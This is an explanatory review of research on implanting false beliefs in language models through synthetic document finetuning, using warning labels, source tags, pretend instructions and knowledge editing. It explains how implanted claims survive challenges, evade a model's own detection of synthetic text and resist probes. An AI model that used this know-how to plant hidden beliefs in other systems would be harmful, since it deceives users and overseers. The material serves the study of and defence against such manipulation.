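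The researchers used three labels: the generic warning, the longer one that summarised the false story and named its errors, and one meant to be hard to miss, which called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". After training, they asked open and two-option multiple-choice questions about each claim, and ran the context comparison between the false world and the real one.

The labels reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. This was true of both the detailed label and the conspicuous one.

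A warning might affect a chat model more in a conversation, the format it has learned to respond to, so the researchers also generated synthetic chats. In one, a user asks for a reading list for apprentice chefs, and the assistant presents 450°F as the professional standard for cakes. Without warnings, training on both the user's and the assistant's messages implanted claims as well as training on documents did. The researchers then put the warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Both placements lowered belief in egregious claims, and the warning in the question lowered it slightly more. Neither affected belief in the more plausible claims.

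It would be a mistake to conclude that a label has no influence on how a model learns a plausible claim. With 40,000 documents, belief in such claims may be so strong that a moderate weakening doesn't show. Suppose that a model's belief rate depends on a score $s$, which adds the effect of training to how plausible the model found the claim beforehand:

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

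A plausible claim starts at −2 and an egregious one at −6. Training adds 8 if the documents are unlabelled and 6 if they are labelled as false.

| Claim | Before training | After unlabelled documents | After labelled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 12% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Egregious | 0.2% | 88% | 50% |

The label removes a quarter of the training's effect in both rows, but a researcher would notice the reduction only in the second. The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the shape of the curve. Slocum and colleagues fitted a similar curve to their results from documents without labels. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted how well implantation worked, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests.

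If this is right, a label might matter more in smaller training runs. When a debunked rumour appears in 3,000 training documents, the model is near the point where it starts to believe the rumour, and a label that weakened the effect of each document could prevent that. Developers still should not rely on labels when training on many documents that assert the same claim.

A label could also make a model more hesitant about a claim without changing the belief rate, which leaves out ambiguous answers.

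### The model can recognise the warning

Slocum and colleagues showed models the labelled documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy. The models easily picked out the warning and recognised that the documents were false, so the failure doesn't come from being unable to understand the labels. The researchers suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or use it and absorb the claims anyway.

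Models can also learn from unlabelled documents that they judge to be machine-written. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-written 40 of the training documents looked. For most claims, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning, but training on them still changed its answers. The fine-tuned models then rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For the Kansas vote and the drug approval, they rated them as more realistic than real web pages. Training can therefore weaken a model's ability to recognise synthetic documents, which a developer might hope would protect it.

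Giving models general information about SDF didn't reduce their belief in the implanted claims either. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post that explains SDF, then implanted the false claims. In another, they put the post in the system prompt of a model that already had an implanted claim.

These results are less surprising given that fine-tuning trains a model to predict a document's text, not to judge whether the document is true. Even if the model classifies a travel guide as false, it is still trained to predict the guide's text.

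### Why a label needn't limit what the model learns

With a label $\ell$ in front of each document, the next-token loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid \ell, x_{1:k})$$

Every probability in the sum is conditional on the label. A model could reduce the loss by learning to write about Grenholm as the capital only after a warning, and keep answering "Ostrel" everywhere else. It could reduce the loss just as much by simply learning that Grenholm is the capital. The training data don't favour the first solution over the second, since every document about Grenholm has the label and the unlabelled web pages aren't about Velmora.

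The first solution also requires more of the model, because it has to connect each statement about Grenholm with a warning that may be hundreds of tokens back. Making that connection doesn't reduce the loss. This may be why training tends towards the second solution, although the loss alone doesn't prove it.

The standard recipe puts a meaningless tag at the top of documents, which teaches the model to bring up the implanted claim mainly when the tag is present. Questions to the trained model don't include the tag, so the model mentions the claim less often in answers on other subjects. But it still treats the claim as true when asked about it directly. The model seems to have learned a condition for mentioning the claim, but not for believing it. Labelling documents as false could have the same result.

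Text before a document can have a stronger influence than this. Apollo Research put prompts from its own tests in front of the training documents. This was the most effective way it found to make some models recall the implanted facts during those tests, but it badly damaged other models' ability to work as chat assistants.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models to depend on such text. They generated documents about up to 10,000 false facts, put the relevant fact in a tagged block before each document, and computed the loss only on the document. They then put a false fact from outside the training set in the block and tested whether the model acted on it without attributing it to the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so in 9% of its answers to simple questions before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after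 training on 10,000.

Their training data differ from the labelled documents in two ways that could explain why the models learned to use the block. First, the block helps the model predict the text. A model that reads "Grenholm is the capital of Velmora" can better guess what a document about Velmora will contain. A generic warning is the same on every document, so it doesn't help in this way. Second, the researchers added ordinary instructions with an empty block or no block, and trained the model to respond as the original model would. The model can learn from these examples what to do when the block is missing.

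The experiment doesn't establish what the model learned about the false facts in its training set, because the test facts came from outside that set. It is still good evidence that training can make a model's use of a claim depend on earlier text when this helps the model fit the training data.

### Telling the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of framing that did prevent a leak. They returned to synthetic chats and opened each one with a system prompt that described the false world, labelled it as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. The assistant then answered the user as if the claims were true. When the researchers removed the system prompt after training and asked their questions, the model no longer treated either the egregious or the plausible claims as true.

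Here the instruction was present only during training, whereas in the researchers' earlier test of pretending, an untrained model had the instruction in its prompt while it answered.

They also put a similar instruction at the top of documents, together with a summary of the false story. This worked better than any of the warnings, but not as well as the instruction did in chats.

| What the training text contains | In documents | In chats |
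|---|---|---|
| No label | Model adopts most claims | Model adopts most claims |
| Warning that the content is false | Less belief in egregious claims, little or no change for others | Less belief in egregious claims, no change for others |
| Instruction to pretend that the content is true | No belief in egregious claims, much less on the comparison of two worlds | No belief in any of the claims |

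In the table, only the instruction combined with the chat format completely stopped the plausible claims from being implanted. Chats without the instruction still implanted the claims, and warnings that the content was false were not enough on their own in either format.

This success is less useful for teaching a denial than it appears. The model went back to treating the true claims as true because it had known them before the training. If a model already answers "Tarsk" and a developer trains it to pretend that Tarsk is the capital, the best the developer can expect is that it will still answer "Tarsk". The instruction can stop a model from adopting a new falsehood, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can remove one the model already believes.

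### Is role-play the explanation?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model treats the chats as role-play. On this view, training changes how the model behaves when it plays a character, but not its ordinary truthful behaviour. Warnings fail because they contain no instruction to play a character, so the training changes the model's ordinary answers. The instruction works less well in documents because a document has no assistant to take on a role. Instructions to pretend are unusual at the top of a web article, whereas chat models have had a lot of practice in following system prompts.

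The hypothesis fits the results and explains the difference between chats and documents better than the idea that models ignore labels. But the researchers inferred it from the models' answers. They did not trace the weight changes to a part of the network that handles role-play, and they present the hypothesis only as likely.

Research on a technique called inoculation prompting suggests another possibility. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising. If the model already writes Spanish when instructed to, it predicts the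 Spanish well from the start, so learning it requires little change to the weights.

A pretend instruction could work in the same way. With the false world described in the system prompt and an order to go along with it, the model would already give most of the training answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, sketches a mathematical model of how much of a trained change remains once the instruction is gone. A simplified version is

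$$\text{change without the instruction} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{start}})$$

For the Velmora example, $T_{\text{data}}$ is the share of training answers that treat Grenholm as the capital, and $T_{\text{start}}$ is the same share for the untrained model's answers when it is given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose $k$ is 0.8 and all the training answers name Grenholm. If the untrained model never names Grenholm, training raises the rate at which the model names it without the instruction by 80 percentage points. If a warning about a false story leads the untrained model to name Grenholm 30% of the time, training adds 56 points, which would still be a serious leak. With an instruction to pretend, the untrained model might already name Grenholm 95% of the time, so training would add only 4 points.

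This would also explain why the effect is weaker in documents. A chat model reliably follows a system prompt, but it has had less training in following an instruction at the top of an article. It would therefore predict the false text in a document less well, and training would change the weights more.

Two experiments give some direct support to Tan and colleagues' account. In the first, they trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in general. A system prompt stating that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors reduced this effect, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not, so the prompt's meaning matters and not just its presence. In the second, a prompt that depended on an invented association worked only after the model had learned the association.

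The label that summarised the false story is a problem for this account. The summary should have made the documents less surprising, yet belief in plausible claims hardly fell. Perhaps the summary was too short to predict most of what a document contained. A warning may also raise the probability the model assigns to a correction, so a long text without one remains surprising. Neither explanation is fully convincing. The account would be stronger if someone measured the loss on the same documents with each label before training.

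The two explanations differ on what the model should have learned. If training changed only how the model plays a role, the model should have learned the invented details in the chats, such as the name of the architect who built Grenholm's parliament, and be able to give them in another role-play. If the instruction mostly stopped the model from learning, the model should know few of them.

To test this, a developer could ask the model to pretend that Velmora's capital had moved to Grenholm, without describing the false world again, and count how many details from the training chats it repeated. Restoring the original system prompt would not test this, because the prompt contains the story and a model that was never trained on the chats could repeat it too.

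The two accounts may both be partly right. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, and found that some system prompts could still bring out the general bad behaviour. One was "You write insecure code", which they hadn't used in training and which doesn't ask for bad behaviour in general. So at least in that experiment, the models had learned something that ordinary questions did not reveal. A model trained to pretend that Grenholm is the capital might likewise answer "Ostrel" in normal use, but use Grenholm when a user asks for a spy novel set in Velmora's capital.

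## Can a model learn to use labels to decide what to believe?

A model can learn to do this, at least in small experiments. If one label has accompanied true statements in its training data and another has accompanied false ones, the model later absorbs new statements more readily under the first label. The model had no such evidence about the warnings in the previous section, because nothing else in the fine-tuning data showed whether the documents under them were true.

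Suppose two newspapers, the Gazette and the Courier, report on Velmora. The Gazette's reports have always agreed with everything else in the model's training text, and the Courier's never have. The Courier then reports that the capital has moved to Grenholm. A reader who knew both papers would doubt it. A model that had learned to use source labels would be less affected by the report than if the Gazette had published it.

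### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They used facts about 4,000 famous people but replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Short statements linked an alias to the person it stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings, so neither meant anything to the model beforehand.

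In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model trained on these statements and, as separate texts, on questions and answers about the aliases. Under the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person named in the statement, and under the unreliable tag they never did. The second stage contained only statements, about new aliases and new people. Here is one example of each kind, with "kfmwqa" as the reliable tag and "zrtovb" as the unreliable one:

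| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, statement | kfmwqa xyz Cleopatra | zrtovb abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? UK |
| Stage 2, statement | kfmwqa bgn Darwin | zrtovb qwe Curie |
| Test after stage 2 | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model absorbed the statement | Scientist | Scientist |

The model more often gave the answer that fitted a statement when the statement had the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant", and their graphs show averages over 20 runs. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did worse overall, but the gap between the tags was substantially larger.

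The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of statement equally well, but it used one kind more than the other when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, even though they used ordinary fine-tuning throughout.

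They then made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a statement fitted the questions and answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than that evidence, and the model absorbed wrong statements under the mostly reliable tag more than correct ones under the mostly unreliable tag. A model like this could believe the Gazette's rare mistakes even when other training text contradicted them.

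The unreliable tag didn't fully stop the model from absorbing false statements either. In the first stage, the training data included five questions and answers about each alias, and a sixth question was held back as a test. On the test questions, the model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable statement than on aliases with no statement, even though the five training answers contradicted the unreliable statement. The researchers suspect that seeing the alias next to the name was enough to cause this.

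The second stage also included statements under a third tag, which the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases in these statements, the model did better than it did under the reliable tag. This is hard to explain, because if the first stage had simply taught the model to trust the reliable tag, the model should have done better under that tag. It did do better under the reliable tag when the researchers merged the two stages into one.

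The basic effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion weights and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in an image classifier, which suggests that it isn't specific to one model. But these systems are small by current standards, and the data were artificial. Real documents are longer and rarely come with a label that is always right.

### How a label can change what a model learns

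A possible explanation comes from the way training on one text affects a model's answers to questions about it. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. Training on a statement $d$ moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, against the gradient of its loss. For a question $q$ about the same alias, the loss then changes by approximately

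$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_d \cdot \nabla L_q$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the statement also makes the matching answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the statement with almost no effect on the answer. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a cosine similarity of 0.5 lowers the question's loss by 0.05, and a similarity of zero leaves it unchanged.

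Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity for the second-stage statements and their questions before the model had trained on any of them. It was higher under the reliable tag, so the first stage had already prepared the model to learn more from statements with that tag. The researchers suspect that training on small random batches encourages gradients to line up. In a related experiment, larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. But those models also did worse on everything else, so batch size may not be the reason the effect weakened.

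Alternatively, the model might remember which tag each statement had and discount statements with unreliable tags when it answers. The researchers tested this by using probes to predict, from the model's activations on a question, which tag had appeared with the alias. The probes succeeded when the alias came first, as in "qwe zrtovb Curie", but failed when the tag came first, as in "zrtovb qwe Curie".

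The next-token loss probably explains the difference. When the alias comes first, the model has to predict the tag from it and so learns to connect them, but it never has to do this when the tag comes first. A warning at the top of a travel guide comes before any mention of Velmora, just as the tags that the probes couldn't recover came before their aliases. In "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk", the "not" comes after the subject, so training teaches the model to predict it from "Velmora".

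The reliable tag had the advantage in both orders, so a label can affect learning even if the model doesn't retain it. But the label's position could matter a great deal if a developer wants the model to tell users that a claim came from a discredited source.

### Why credible names made little difference

Slocum and colleagues tested a similar idea on realistic documents. They had Claude revise a finished set of documents supporting false claims to vary the credibility of the sources, with as few other changes as possible. One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed affiliations and other signs of credibility. All three versions implanted the claims about equally well.

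A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests. The drop was clearest in the context comparison, where the model must choose between two highly technical descriptions. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

These results may be compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In their experiment, the tags had predicted which answers were right earlier in the same training. In the documents about false claims, nothing showed the model that real institutions were right more often than invented ones. Any extra trust in a famous name would have had to come from pre-training, where famous names also appear in false stories. As with the warnings, the large number of documents could also have hidden a modest effect of the source's name.

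An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) supports the idea that a source's track record matters. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave different descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two. The researchers varied how often they matched TechNews. After fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, they asked it about the other 20 chatbots.

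| How often TechNews had matched | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 gave the more reliable source's answer nearly every time, even when that source had been right only three times out of four. This effect looks much stronger than that of the random tags, but the task was also easier, because GPT-3 always had two competing descriptions and only had to repeat one. If the more reliable Gazette placed the capital in Ostrel and the Courier placed it in Grenholm, a similar model would probably answer "Ostrel". It might still believe the Courier if the Gazette had published nothing on the subject. The researchers also tried to make the model behave as the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

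The wording of a label may matter less than the kind of text it has appeared with. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each web page's address before its text during pre-training, and found that meaningless strings worked as well as readable addresses. The researchers concluded that a label can help just by showing which documents belong together. They measured how efficiently the model learned in general, not whether it believed particular claims, but the finding is consistent with the results for random tags. It also makes the possible failure of a plainly worded warning less surprising.

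Models may also have poor ideas of which real sources are reliable. The 2026 paper *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* covers the simpler case in which the source is in the prompt. Models did not change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and a source's popularity influenced them slightly more than its reliability. How far the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.089 with the sources' true reliability and 0.46 with the models' own estimates of it. So the models did use their opinions of sources to some extent, but those opinions were often wrong. Bigger and newer models were better at recognising true claims, but no better at favouring reliable sources.

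### Teaching a model to accept any tagged claim

In their experiment from the previous section, Sutradhar and Roger instead used the label to state each document's claim. For example, the label "The capital of Velmora is Grenholm" came before a travel guide to Grenholm. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in the label, so that researchers could test how models behave under false beliefs without training a new model for each belief.

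The belief rate for new tagged claims rose with the number of training claims, reaching 86% with 10,000. The number of documents per claim mattered less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims, the rate was 21% with one document per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Training on many different claims favors learning a general rule about the tag.

The training data also included documents with true claims in the tag. If every tagged claim had been false, the model could have learned that the tag marks falsehoods and that it should write as if they were true, which would be closer to pretending than to believing. Because some tagged claims were true, the tag still predicted the document's content but no longer signalled that the content was false. Someone trying to teach a model that claims are false would instead want a label that appears only on false claims.

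The tag did not automatically confine false beliefs to prompts that contained it. With the tag present, belief was equally common at all three learning rates tested, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest learning rate. Even at that rate, a model trained on documents alone, without the ordinary instructions that taught it how to behave when the tag was empty or missing, affirmed false claims 56% of the time with no tag. The comparison figure for ordinary SDF models, each trained on documents about one claim, was 10%. The extra errors might come from claims absorbed in training, or the model might have become more likely to accept whatever a question implied.

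Belief in tagged claims was also weaker than belief from ordinary SDF. After a user challenged the model twice, it still maintained the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but ordinary SDF models did so more often. The rule carried over less reliably to false claims from two public datasets, where the belief rate on simple questions rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000.

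High scores can be misleading. The larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of the false claims, but it did this without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It seems mainly to have followed the tag as an instruction. For smaller models, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded acting on a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the models' scores on many tests, but as the researchers acknowledge, a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

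### Looking for unspoken disbelief

To check whether the model was privately treating tagged claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens. This tool, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates a hidden state into words that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. It first measures how small changes to the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$ affect the final hidden states of that token and later ones, then averages over many texts:

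$$J^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_{i,\;j \geq i,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(\text{final})}}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix gives an estimate of its effect on the model's final state. The model's usual output step then turns that estimate into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J^{(l)} h_i^{(l)})\big)$$

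$W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens can refer to concepts that never appear in the answer. For instance, when Claude played another character, the lens showed that it represented its responses as fictional.

Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the top ten tokens at each of the middle layers. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, before the user's question.

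| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Other models' false claims | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not in training | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two lists when it read a false claim. After prompt-conditioned SDF, false claims inside the tag looked almost the same as true ones. The difference was still tiny when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so a failure of the old lens doesn't explain it.

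This is good evidence that the model wasn't marking the claims as false while going along with them. It is weaker evidence that the model believed them, because a model that never assessed a claim could also produce few falsity words. The count of falsity words didn't predict which false claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend when challenged (correlation 0.03). The lens can also only detect concepts that fit in a single token.

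Training also made the model less likely to register false statements outside the tag. When a separate set of false statements appeared in the system prompt without a tag, the average count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. The count fell almost to zero inside the tag, so the model had also learned something specific to the tag.

### Would a "false" label produce a denial?

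Training a model to accept what a tag states does not teach it to reject what a label calls false. In the experiments by Sutradhar and Roger, the tag and the document always agreed, so the training data had no examples showing the model which to follow when they conflict. They would conflict if, for example, the label "It is false that Grenholm is the capital of Velmora" came before a guide that treats Grenholm as the capital.

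The unreliable tag comes closer to teaching a model that a claim is false, but it mainly shows that a model can learn less from a tagged statement. If the model doesn't describe "qwe" as a scientist after training on "zrtovb qwe Curie", it might have learned that "qwe" is not Curie, which would be a denial, or it might have learned nothing about "qwe".

A developer could try to teach a model to reject claims that are labelled false. The first stage of training might contain labelled travel guides to many other invented countries, along with questions whose answers reject the guides' claims. The second stage would contain only the labelled guide to Grenholm. If the model then answered "no" when asked whether Grenholm was Velmora's capital, and "yes" when asked about a capital from an unlabelled guide, it would have learned to use the label to reject claims.

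Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real words in place of random tags. They skipped the first stage and trained the model on statements that used "is" or "is not", such as "qwe is not Curie". When asked whom an alias stood for, the model gave names from "is" statements more often than names from "is not" statements. But "is" statements had no such advantage on questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in. This could mean that neither kind of statement had much effect on those answers, or that "qwe is not Curie" made the model as likely to give Curie's country as "qwe is Curie" did.

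## Does replacing a fact make the model deny the old one?

Replacing a fact can make the model deny the old one if the two facts exclude each other and the training text describes the new one in detail. When Slocum and colleagues used SDF to replace true facts with false ones, their models usually rejected the true version afterwards, even when told to doubt what they had learned. Edits made with methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are much less reliable. A model edited to answer "Ostrel" may give that answer, then retract it in the next sentence and name Tarsk instead.

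Replacement avoids the main problem with editing a denial into the model, because training makes the correct answer more likely. But the new fact doesn't mention Tarsk, so the model has to infer that Tarsk is no longer the capital.

### When the new fact rules out the old one

Let $X$ be "Tarsk is the capital" and $Y$ be "Ostrel is the capital". By the rules of probability,

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } Y) + P(X \text{ and not } Y) \leq P(X \text{ and } Y) + 1 - P(Y)$$

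If a model gives $Y$ a probability of 0.95 of being the capital and rules out a second capital, it can give $X$ a probability of at most 0.05. If it instead gives a probability of 0.10 that both cities are capitals, the limit rises to 0.15. For two languages that the same person might speak, the limit can be close to 1, so learning that the person speaks one is almost no evidence about whether they speak the other.

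Probabilities that follow such rules are called coherent, and coherence is a common minimum standard for rational belief. Slocum and colleagues based their idea of belief partly on philosophical work, including a 2024 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues on how rational belief revision should work in language models. A model that revised its beliefs coherently would lower its probability for Tarsk as it raised its probability for Ostrel. It would also change its answers about where the ministries are, but not its answers about Velmora's mountains.

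A model can learn to complete "The capital of Velmora is" with "Ostrel" instead of "Tarsk" without learning to deny that Tarsk is the capital, because the next-token loss doesn't enforce the denial. The two names compete for probability as the next word, but so do words that are logically compatible. Raising the probability of "Italian" after "She speaks" usually lowers that of "French", although she could speak both. The answer to "Is Tarsk the capital of Velmora?" depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which training on Ostrel may not affect.

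Dates matter too. If the government moved last year, the model should deny that Tarsk is the capital but still affirm that it was.

The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted differ in how firmly they exclude what the model knew before:

| Implanted claim | What the model knew before | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas voters approved the 2022 abortion amendment | They rejected it | No, a vote has one result |
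| Gravity follows an inverse cube law | It follows an inverse square law | No, if each law is meant to hold everywhere |
| Professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes | The usual temperature is 350°F | Yes, if bakers disagree or recipes differ |
| An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing about that month | There is no old fact to exclude |

### Three methods on 24 claims

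The full set has 24 claims: nine egregious, five subtle, five about recent events covered by the training data, and five about events after the training data ends. The last five are a weak test of denial, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Its answers often agreed with them even before any change to the model.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, and tried to give each method a fair chance. For prompting, they asked Claude for 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the best one for each claim. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence facts and rewrote each as a subject with an old object and a new one.

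This rewriting was awkward. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the missing details makes the sentence longer, so the representation AlphaEdit takes from it contains much besides the subject. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each fact didn't reliably help.

AlphaEdit mostly failed on indirect tasks, while prompting and SDF both did well on all but the egregious claims. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, the SDF model answered that they should and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model gave ordinary arguments for both sides and didn't mention the effect. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. A developer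 who used it could get a model that names Ostrel as the capital but still writes that ambassadors go to Tarsk.

The variety of the SDF documents helps explain the difference. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of one description instead, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The SDF claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

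### Telling the model to doubt the new fact

Slocum and colleagues told each model to doubt its fine-tuning, then asked whether the Kansas amendment had passed or been defeated. The Kansas vote is a good test because the question offers both results. In the description of the false world, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, with no mention of a defeat.

The SDF model answered that the measure had passed, and gave the invented margin. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both answered that voters had defeated it, and the AlphaEdit model added that it was not bound by any fine-tuning. Across all the claims, the instruction lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. The prompted models had kept the old fact and returned to it when given the instruction.

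The researchers showed the SDF model a text about the vote and said that the text contained false beliefs. The model raised a confused objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. SDF models generally failed to find the implanted falsehood unless it was among the least plausible. In another version of the test, they were somewhat more likely to find it if told that a different model had written the text.

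In the four-turn debates, SDF models often argued back with details from the training documents. The prompted model in the Kansas debate eventually apologised and called its account "problematic", but it never stated that voters had rejected the amendment. It gave up the new claim without returning to the old one.

Longer reasoning hardly changed belief in the implanted claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. One answer about cakes still described 350°F as common advice, but rejected it as the right temperature and settled on 450°F.

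That is a reasonable way to reconcile the two temperatures, but SDF models also tried to reconcile claims that were incompatible. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accepted both the facts and the claim. Accepting both is incoherent, even though it makes the new belief look robust.

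Strong evidence in the prompt could still make models revert to the old fact. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real world, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. Unmodified models were just as easily swayed in the other direction, so this probably doesn't mean SDF had left a hidden belief in the old fact.

Cao and colleagues used two prompts from earlier work to test how well edits hold up when challenged. The first contains the edited answer along with an objection that it can't be right and that the answer is clearly something else. The second states the old fact, includes a reply in which the model appears to agree and apologise, and then repeats the question. The table shows the percentage of 120 CounterFact edits for which the model produced the new answer.

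| Method | GPT-2 XL, no doubt | GPT-2 XL, "it can't be" | GPT-2 XL, old fact stated | Llama 2 7B, no doubt | Llama 2 7B, "it can't be" | Llama 2 7B, old fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97 | 17 | 3 | 45 | 1 | 66 |
| ROME | 100 | 36 | 7 | 100 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 25 | 3 | 100 | 12 | 54 |
| New fact in the prompt | 99 | 6 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| MEGA | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

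ROME's edits never failed without a prompt expressing doubt, but most failed when either prompt was added. These models are old and small, and the scores depend heavily on wording. The second prompt was meant to be stronger, yet Llama 2 kept the ROME edits far more often under it than under the first. A low score also doesn't show that the model returned to the old fact, since the first prompt requires a different answer and any word other than the edited answer would count as a failure.

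MEGA, the researchers' own method, leaves the weights unchanged. It adjusts the model's activations towards the new answer whenever a prompt resembles the edit. Its nearly perfect scores may only show that this adjustment outweighs the rest of the prompt. If so, a user with good evidence that the government had moved back to Tarsk might also fail to persuade the model.

### Does the old fact look false inside the model?

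After SDF, the standard probe usually classified the old answer as false and the new one as true, except for the most egregious claims. This is Slocum and colleagues' most direct evidence that replacing a fact affects how the model represents the old one.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prompted models also did well on this test, even though they readily returned to the old fact when told to doubt the new one. The probe seems to detect the answer the model is currently going along with, and this may differ from what it would say under pressure. When the researchers repeated the test with the instruction to doubt, prompted models' scores fell further than those of SDF models, which matches how the models answered.

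The other reason is that the multiple-choice questions showed both the old and the new answer, so a verdict of "false" on the old one might mean only that the model preferred the new one. SDF had a smaller effect on chat exchanges, where the probe was less accurate.

The adversarial probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all five claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. So the replacements with the least existing knowledge to overwrite most resembled genuine knowledge.

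When the new claim was egregiously false, the replacement was fragile on nearly every test. Given descriptions of the false world and the real one, a model often judged the real one more likely. This should be encouraging for corrections, since a true replacement will often fit the model's other knowledge better than the old mistake did. But a model with outdated knowledge can also judge a true claim implausible, as happens with many real news events.

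### What happens to related claims and their negations?

If a model accepts a new fact, it should assign a lower probability than before to the negation of anything that fact implies. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this by fine-tuning two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on documents about three false claims: incorrect instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that vary by location.

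For each claim, a language model wrote 20 related statements that the claim would make more likely, along with their negations. One statement for the dwarf planet claim was that science curricula in 2025 had been updated. A probe then estimated how strongly the tested model's activations represented each statement as true. It worked much like the standard truth probe, but its weights were the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, $w = \mu_T - \mu_F$.

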